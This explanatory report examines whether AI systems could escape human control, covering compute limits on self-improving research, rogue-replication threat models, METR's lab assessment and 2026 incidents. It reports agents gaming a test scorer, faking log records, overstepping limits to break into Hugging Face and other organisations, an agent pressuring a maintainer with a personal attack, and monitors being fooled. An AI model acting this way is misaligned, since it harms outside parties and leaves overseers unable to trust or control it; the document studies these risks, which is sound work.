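AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, while the final training runs of its models took 10%. If a company had 20 million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

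Clark's view that most progress comes from making systems bigger strengthens this objection, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could not make its systems bigger.

How serious the problem is depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, for example by designing better experiments so that they need fewer. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If compute and researchers have equal weight, and both start at 1, research input is

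R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. A low σ means that it is hard to substitute one for the other. The next table shows how much research input increases if a company adds researchers but no compute.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
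|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | About 330 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research input only up to a ceiling. Once input reaches that ceiling, progress slows because new ideas keep getting harder to find, so it can't accelerate indefinitely unless ideas become easier to find.

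A ceiling of 16 could still allow a considerable burst of progress. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, software efficiency was doubling every three months, and research input immediately rises to the ceiling. The pace of progress jumps to 5.3 times its old level and then falls. After six months, software is 22 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken about 13 months at the old pace. With a ceiling of 2, software is only 4.2 times as efficient after six months, which is hardly better than without the extra researchers.

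This makes the compute bottleneck at least as important to Cotra's forecast as the value of r. Without a bottleneck, a thousandfold increase in research input could cause an explosion within weeks. With a σ of 0.8, even unlimited researchers would make little more than a year of progress in half a year. That might be enough for AI to outdo people at everything if it was already close, but not if it was several years away.

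### The evidence on substitution

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have bought much more compute per researcher.

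By this measure, σ was 2.58 (the last row of the table). At that value, a lack of compute would not prevent an explosion, which would depend on whether r was above 1.

An idea that works in a small AI model can fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow as AI models do. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute in their model with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best AI models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

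The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Their estimates could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over the decade, though not if it was constant at some other value.

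There are some good replies to the objection. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a better-staffed company might learn to do this more reliably. AIs could also choose their experiments more carefully, or concentrate on improvements that need little testing.

More efficient software would let the company run a given experiment with less compute, but this is a less convincing reply because the software would also make the company's best models more powerful for the same compute. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as those models' training runs, the company still cannot run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version takes this into account.

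There is also evidence that some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, gives large gains when a company trains a model with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if most improvements are like this, better algorithms would eventually stop helping until a company had more chips to run them on.

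An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute, and see how much progress each team makes. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

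### Accelerating at some things but not others

Faster progress in AI research might not produce the broad ability that Cotra's route requires, including skill with weapons and industry, because the feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities, which help AIs improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

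AIs could improve faster in some fields than in others because they learn fastest where they can check their own work. An AI that changes some training code can soon see whether the code runs faster. In biology, it might have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Chan and colleagues add that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, so AIs will increasingly have to learn from data they generate themselves. This already works well in mathematics and programming, but it is unclear how well it will work elsewhere.

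AI research could also stop accelerating because AIs run out of things to improve. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, an AI can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AIs quickly improve the parts of the process they are good at and then have to wait for progress on the rest.

Tasks that are hard to automate won't necessarily stop an explosion in AI progress if AI takes them over quickly enough. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Houlden and two economists found that this could happen in principle when AI automates research on both software and chips. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

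AIs that were superhuman only at programming could still be dangerous, because they might be very good at breaking into computers and hiding there. They would be less likely to acquire the physical defences in Cotra's main route, at least until they had learned to do much more.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Faster AI progress does not prove that an intelligence explosion is under way, because a single good idea can speed up progress without making the next idea easier to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. The acceleration began when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, long before AIs did much research.

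AI can also make researchers faster without speeding up AI progress much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. If the index rises 14 points a year, productivity would have to increase about sevenfold every year.

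They then estimated the actual productivity gain per point. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI gave the company no help at the start and later made its staff four times as productive, as staff estimated in April, the gain would be only 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because such estimates tend to be too high.

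This is fairly good evidence that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in the first half of 2026. It is weaker evidence about December, because the 9% is an average over more than a year and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues also published their estimate in September, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic was still adding staff and chips during that time, so the speedup does not show that the loop would continue without them.

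## How AI systems could come to run outside anyone's control

Even if AI research did speed itself up, the much more capable systems it produced would start out on their developer's servers, where staff could switch them off. To end up outside anyone's control, they would need a reason to evade control, a chance to run unwatched, and resources, mainly chips and electricity or the money to pay for them. They would also have to multiply faster than people could find and delete them.

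An AI could come to run outside anyone's control without breaking out of a company. Thieves could steal its weights, or the developer could publish them, and someone could then run a copy and lose the ability to stop it. AIs could also stay inside the company and secretly use its chips. That would give them the computing power they need, but anyone who looked in the right place could find them.

### Rogue replication

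*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written for METR by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, analyses how this could happen outside AI companies. It was published in November 2024, when AI agents could still handle only short tasks. In its scenario, a capable model gets out of its developer's possession and some copies come to run without human control. These copies earn money, honestly or by fraud, and buy computing hardware to run more copies, which earn more money. The growing population hides so that the authorities cannot shut it all down.

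The three researchers found no decisive barrier to such a population growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. They also thought it would be impractical for the authorities to shut down computer clusters that the AIs had hidden. But they disagreed about how likely any of this was.

A sequence of events can be very unlikely even without a decisive barrier, because each stage can fail for ordinary reasons. If there were four stages, each with a 30% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the chance of all four succeeding would be less than 1%. "Impractical" is also a weaker standard than Cotra's, because police might give up long before an army did.

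A population of rogue AIs grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. Suppose that every month each copy earns 1.5 times what it costs to run, and that the surplus pays for more copies. After a year there would be about 130 times as many. But if people found and deleted a third of the copies every month, the population would not grow. Its earnings would probably also fall over time, because AI companies would keep releasing better models that could do the same work, while the rogue copies would keep their old weights unless they could improve themselves.

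Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge have built a prototype of a self-spreading AI program. The prototype is relevant to the last step, growth in numbers, but it is not evidence of a motive, because its makers designed it to spread. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, a program of this kind depends on a capable model, which needs far more computing power than most hacked machines have. If the program instead uses a model running on a company's servers, the company can cut it off.

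### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. They also supplied unpublished information about what their models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

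To study whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents did well on long software projects where they could easily check their progress, but much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. An AI would need these skills to stay hidden from people looking for it, so this weakness helps explain why METR thought the agents could not make a small rogue deployment highly robust.

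METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But the list depends on what companies chose to share, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Anthropic's own publications supplied 21 of the cases, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because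 its models behave worse.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious version of Claude, to test whether such a model could start a rogue deployment without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, and METR thought they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read them. The models METR studied could not work through long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a model would have had much more trouble keeping its plans private than the researcher did. This protection will last only as long as models keep reasoning in text that people can read and companies check it.

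### How far to trust the assessment

The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could withdraw without METR telling the public if it did so before approving the release of its unpublished information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

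METR also admitted that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and they saw a draft only a week before the planned publication date. METR stands by its conclusions. Its general verdict seems more trustworthy than the impression the report gives of any single company, because METR deliberately left out much of what would distinguish them.

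The report's age is now a bigger problem. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but on 5 December its home page did not feature a second risk report. The best recent evidence comes from things that went wrong.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for other agents. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

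No person directed any of this. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Long-running agents recruited those that had little time left. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, and they looked for clues in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They got from a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

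OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's own systems. The first warning came from software that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But by the morning of 12 July the attack was also running out of agents. Many of the attacking agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer. To persist, a population of agents would have needed some way to continue past the time limits on its runs.

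OpenAI took much longer to respond, although it had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an earlier run of the same hacking test. They saw that the agents were passing messages but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal system and it stopped working, OpenAI found that they had taken administrator-level control of it. The company took the system offline, blocked the methods it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

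The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet in the new round of tests. The next day, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents. It stopped the tests, closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family. They then found one more version, which was handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

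This episode is mostly reassuring about robustness. The agents could run commands on other companies' machines, but the models ran on OpenAI's chips, and the company could stop them by ending its own tests. Still, in the middle of an emergency, OpenAI took six more days to find a version it had overlooked on its own hardware. Nobody has suggested that this version was hiding, and an AI that was trying to hide would presumably have been harder to find.

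The cleanup was also difficult because the agents had left material behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier attack in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. An intrusion can therefore outlast the agents that started it, even if none of them planned for that. There were also traces outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Reuters found ten more websites OpenAI's agents had used to communicate, most of them wikis and similar sites that anyone could post on.

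After this episode, METR's finding from the spring that no agent had effectively tampered with its logs is also out of date. In July, agents faked parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents' stated aim was always to trick the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

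### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Anthropic began on 23 July, checked about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected, so they did not have to escape from anything. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

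In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| AI | What it did without direction | How it ended | How long the developer took to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | About 700 attacked Hugging Face together | Hugging Face stopped them on its systems and many runs ended. OpenAI later shut down the tests | 11 days after they reached the internet |
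| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | It had tried to abort the task first but had no way to do so | About seven months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs | It recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason | Up to about three months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | The public registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour | Up to about three months |
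| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It realised that the target was real and stopped itself | Up to about three months |

In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that the internet they had reached was part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, having concluded after a closer look that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

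It based this partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often admitted that it might do harm, but its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also restarted the research model, which had stopped itself in the original incident, and in most of these repeats it carried on attacking. Its earlier restraint may therefore have been luck, and people would be unwise to count on AIs stopping themselves.

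In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on real systems.

Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents had coordinated with each other, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the task, but it was assessing its own products. It has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR's home page showed no findings from that investigation on 5 December.

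Other developers and testers had similar problems. A testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, Scientific American reported. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected a model to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the causes differed but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of the cases. If he is right, the AIs got their opportunity more through human carelessness than through any skill at hiding, and companies could cheaply remove much of that opportunity.

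Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the transcripts of its three main incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens did well, but a newer kind that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It classified the model's surroundings as simulated because the model's reasoning contained persistent arguments that they were.

### The missing step: resources

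The AIs in these incidents all ran on chips and electricity that someone else provided and paid for. Anthropic said that no model had copied itself out of the company in its first three incidents. A population of AIs would have to copy itself out and obtain its own chips and electricity to survive its developer's efforts to shut it down.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the Hugging Face attack as a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition. The agents did take access, passwords and data that nobody had given them, but they used these to cheat on a test, and data cannot replace the hardware needed to run a large model.

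Mythos 5 has tried, on a small scale, to raise money for something it needed. It needed an email address to publish its software package, and at one point it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It then found a free email service that did not require one. Renting enough chips to run thousands of copies of an AI would be much harder. But an AI with months to try, and a goal that required those chips, might do much better than one that was only trying to finish an exercise.

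Little formal research fills this gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, found only two studies of whether AIs can replicate on their own. One gave weak evidence that they could and the other weak evidence that they could not, so the review rated this ability "speculative", its lowest grade.

### Whether AIs have a motive to evade control

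The usual theoretical argument is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist control, because it will probably achieve more of that goal if it keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The argument applies most strongly to an AI with ambitious, long-term goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task this afternoon would gain little from secretly acquiring computing power.

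What AIs are pursuing matters a great deal, but the evidence on it is poor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covered 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and an AI's awareness of its own situation. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right property, covered it fully and had results that would hold in the real world. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

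Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. It means that some evidence supports the concern but all of it has serious weaknesses. Six of the eight properties, including self-preservation, received the same grade. No study was good enough to show more firmly that an AI had any of the properties. The strongest study in the collection found that models lacked awareness of their situation.

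Deception had the most support, from several independent demonstrations. In some, models pretended to share their developers' aims, and in others they schemed against the people giving them instructions. The main objection is that these experiments show how models behave in situations researchers constructed, often with prompts that practically invite the behaviour. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown in a test may be continuing a familiar story and might accept shutdown the next day. To threaten human control for long, a model would have to keep the same goal across many situations, which a single test cannot show.

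This is a good objection to drawing strong conclusions from any one experiment, and METR gave such demonstrations little weight in its assessment. But the objection does not show that AIs lack lasting goals. Whether or not it counted as a schemer, a copy that was only acting out a story could also do real damage if it had access to real systems.

The review has other limitations. It includes studies chosen partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than negative ones, so it probably makes the danger look better supported than it is. It could also understate the danger, because it covers only models available by mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Some of the missing evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly, since the only fully realistic test of whether an AI would escape and multiply on the internet would be to let it try.

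The incidents of 2026 make it much harder to argue that harmful, uninvited behaviour happens only in artificial experiments, because the AIs attacked real systems and nobody had designed the situations to provoke misbehaviour. In a case from ordinary use, a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind (Anthropic, 2026).

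In all these cases, though, the AI was trying to get something done, and the evidence suggests it broke rules because they were in the way. The July attack even provides some evidence against a drive for self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others cheat. METR found that a number of them crashed or ended their own runs in the process. An agent that cared mainly about its own survival or success would not have done this.

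The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They thought the shared research would be useful, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped. If so, a large population of AIs could work together against its developer's wishes without any of them wanting to escape, as long as one had a bad plan and many others were inclined to help.

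The distinction between finishing a task and pursuing a lasting goal may also become less reassuring as tasks get longer. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to be highly persistent, which is useful in an agent that has to work alone for days. If companies give agents projects that last for months, an agent that tries to get around every obstacle would have a practical reason to avoid being switched off before it finished, even if it had no interest in freedom.

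Anthropic's incidents are some evidence on the other side, since one model tried to abort its task before it broke into anyone's systems and another stopped when it realised its target was real. A much clearer sign of a lasting goal would be an AI that kept trying to stay running after its task was over. In July some agents arranged for information to reach other agents after their own runs had ended, but the information was about how the test scored them.

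## What governments and armed forces could do to destroy it

If a rogue AI population had obtained its own chips and electricity, its developer could no longer shut it down and governments would have to. Their chances of success would depend largely on how many sites the AIs were running at and whether anyone knew where those sites were.

### A few known data centres

A population of AIs would be easiest to destroy if it ran in a few buildings with known addresses. Technicians could switch off the machines, and if the AIs had locked them out, the electricity company could cut the power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call this relatively straightforward technically, as long as the AIs run only in data centres.

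Armed forces could also attack the data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's cloud data centres. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits and that a drone landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). All three went offline, which disrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The authorities also cut power to a cluster of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates because of a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

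Iran's drone attack knocked out two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates but left part of its service there running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. The US military could do much more damage. But cloud companies divide their data centres into separate groups so that customers can keep running when one group fails, and an AI population in the same cloud would have the same protection. An attacker would need to hit every site at almost the same moment, because any site left running could copy the AIs somewhere else.

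Armed forces are already looking for ways to disable computing by attacking its power supply. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with technology companies over AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grid. According to UNN's *Pentagon initiates creation of AI tools for automated cyberattacks*, the main targets were power plants near data centres, because losing them could cripple China's AI.

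### Once the copies have spread

To use power cuts or missiles against an AI, a government has to know where it is running. If many copies were running on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, Barnett and colleagues think finding them could be effectively impossible. They are unsure whether any technical means could shut down that many scattered copies.

The size of a model limits where it can be hidden. A model with 10 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 10 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so running one copy would take at least 16 of them. Sixteen servers would fit in a rented warehouse but not in a spare bedroom. The AIs could split a copy across many home computers, but it would run very slowly because the pieces would have to keep exchanging data. Smaller models can be hidden almost anywhere,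 but they are usually less capable.

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI populations by how capable and how entrenched they are. A very capable AI that has only just escaped still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, so for a short period a modest response might be enough. If nobody acts in time, the AI can acquire money, property and backups, and prepare for the countermeasures it expects. He also describes a swarm of weaker, unsophisticated agents that is hard to eradicate because there are so many of them and they keep copying themselves.

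Politicians from both US parties and some companies support a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. But experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Anyone can download many open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, and a kill switch at a company's data centre wouldn't affect those copies. If a rogue population used such a model, deleting its backups would achieve little because any surviving copy could download the weights again, so people would have to take away its hardware.

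### RAND's three last resorts

In a RAND paper published in November 2025, Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He also assumes that it may be deeply embedded in important systems and able to run without human maintenance. He asks whether the United States could stop it alone, at short notice, with a weapon or tool that works everywhere.

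He examined three options: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that attack the rogue AI.

**Nuclear pulses.** The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates sudden high voltages in wires, which can burn out the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. This would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. Vermeer thought this could work only if four assumptions held:

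1. The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it hurt people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive counterattack.

The damage is very hard to predict. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, which would reduce the 500 volts in the example to 50. Large data centres may happen to have this protection, and many modern devices have some defence against static electricity. Vermeer saw no practical way to find out what would happen without setting off a real pulse. The power grid might be easier to damage than the computers, so the attack could still cut off the AI's electricity, but it would cut off everyone else's too.

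The number of weapons depends on how much land the pulses have to cover. A single explosion produces a pulse of more than 75% of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it, the United States would need

(0.10 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Vermeer offered the 10% as an illustration, and the military would need far fewer weapons if it only had to hit known data centres. But it could then cut their power or use another less harmful method instead. A nuclear pulse is therefore most useful when nobody knows where the AI is, which is also when it takes the most weapons. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and other nuclear powers might retaliate before the last one.

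Governments could try to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to copy itself to new machines and coordinate its copies. But the internet has no central switch. When one route fails, traffic can take another through more than 1,500 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private networks. Many of the organisations that run these systems are outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to stop. Vermeer thought a partial shutdown might be possible for a time, but a clever AI might find ways to communicate that ordinary users could not.

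Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies already running on a machine would keep running, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet. They would also lose many of the services that payments, traffic control and public safety depend on. Gruetzemacher, one of the paper's peer reviewers, argues that a partial shutdown could also disrupt a rogue AI, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading.

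**AI against AI.** A more targeted approach would be to release software that competes with the rogue AI or hunts it. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto the machines the AI was using and take up the processing power it needed. A hunter/killer AI would instead find copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

The hunter could have far more computing power than the rogue AI, because governments and companies could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. But the hunter might need as much independence as its opponent to win, and people might then lose control of it. Restrictions to prevent that could make it too weak. The vermin pose a similar problem, since a built-in kill switch would let people remove them after the crisis but might also let the rogue AI disable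 them. If a hunter escaped everyone's control and proved impossible to destroy, it would meet Cotra's definition even if it had eliminated the original AI.

Vermeer thought AI tools were somewhat more likely to work than the other two options, but called them highly speculative. He suggested combining the options in layers, with nuclear pulses as the last resort, and warned that even this might not be enough.

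The paper concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. It also concludes that preventing such a crisis is especially important because there may be no good way to end one.

### How much the RAND paper shows

Vermeer's conclusion about existing tools does not cover all of them. He left out deterrence, persuasion, and local measures such as cutting the power to data centres or isolating parts of a network. He also left out missile strikes on power stations and computing sites, because a brief first look suggested that they would be hard to extend to the whole world. Cotra's definition allows the US military to use all of these in a long campaign.

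So the paper is good evidence that no single dramatic measure would reliably destroy a worldwide AI population, but weaker evidence that a long campaign would fail. However, most of the methods it omits require people to know where the AIs are, and Vermeer's scenario is frightening largely because people might not know that.

He is more optimistic about defences that people build in advance. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent AI is subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher explains that, under their approach, good security engineering could close off the easy ways for an AI to gain power and leave it with riskier ones, such as persuading people, where it might fail or be caught.

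### Containing the AIs is only half the job

Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the AIs from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. To contain a worldwide population of AIs, people would attack the data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots it depends on. But if people turned everything back on without removing the AIs, they would face roughly the same threat again. The AIs might even be harder to beat the second time, because they would know how people had responded.

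An AI that expected a shutdown could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and arrange for them to restart once life returned to normal. People might be unable to tell whether they had found every copy, so a government could wrongly announce that the AIs had stopped and restore the power. Gruetzemacher sees only two sure remedies, which are to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the computers and networks altogether. He doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was already close to existential. He also thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer tools would be more useful once the AIs are confined and there is more time to search.

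### Why states may find it easy to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), another well-known paper, seems to contradict Vermeer. In it, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue that states can fairly easily disable each other's most advanced AI projects. If one country raced towards an AI that could dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

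"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe actions a state could take against an AI developer. The state would begin by spying on the developer. It could then secretly interfere with training, for example by making chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants. The next step would be missile strikes, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and the last would be a wider conflict.

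Data centres would be difficult to defend. No current defence can protect those above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Both papers can be right because they are about different targets. A company training a leading model needs many chips in a few large buildings, staff, and a reliable power supply, often for months. Its rivals can find all of these. The rogue AI in Vermeer's paper has already finished training and needs only enough hardware to run on, and that hardware could be anywhere.

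Attackers also need to achieve much less to sabotage a rival's training run than to destroy a rogue AI. Ruining the run is enough, even if the developer can start again next year, while a military that leaves a few rogue copies running may have failed. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably accept this, since they warn that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion could be as hard for people to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds.

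On Cotra's main route, sabotage would be most useful in the months when AIs were automating research but still running in their developer's data centres. A government would have to notice the danger in time. If the developer was American, the US government could order it to stop instead of using missiles, but a foreign rival might attack before the US gave that order.

Sabotage by rivals also gives each country a reason to make its AI infrastructure tougher. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter other countries' AI weapons. This could make war less likely, but a data centre with its own power supply and strong defences would also be harder to retake from a rogue AI.

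### When nobody knows who is attacking

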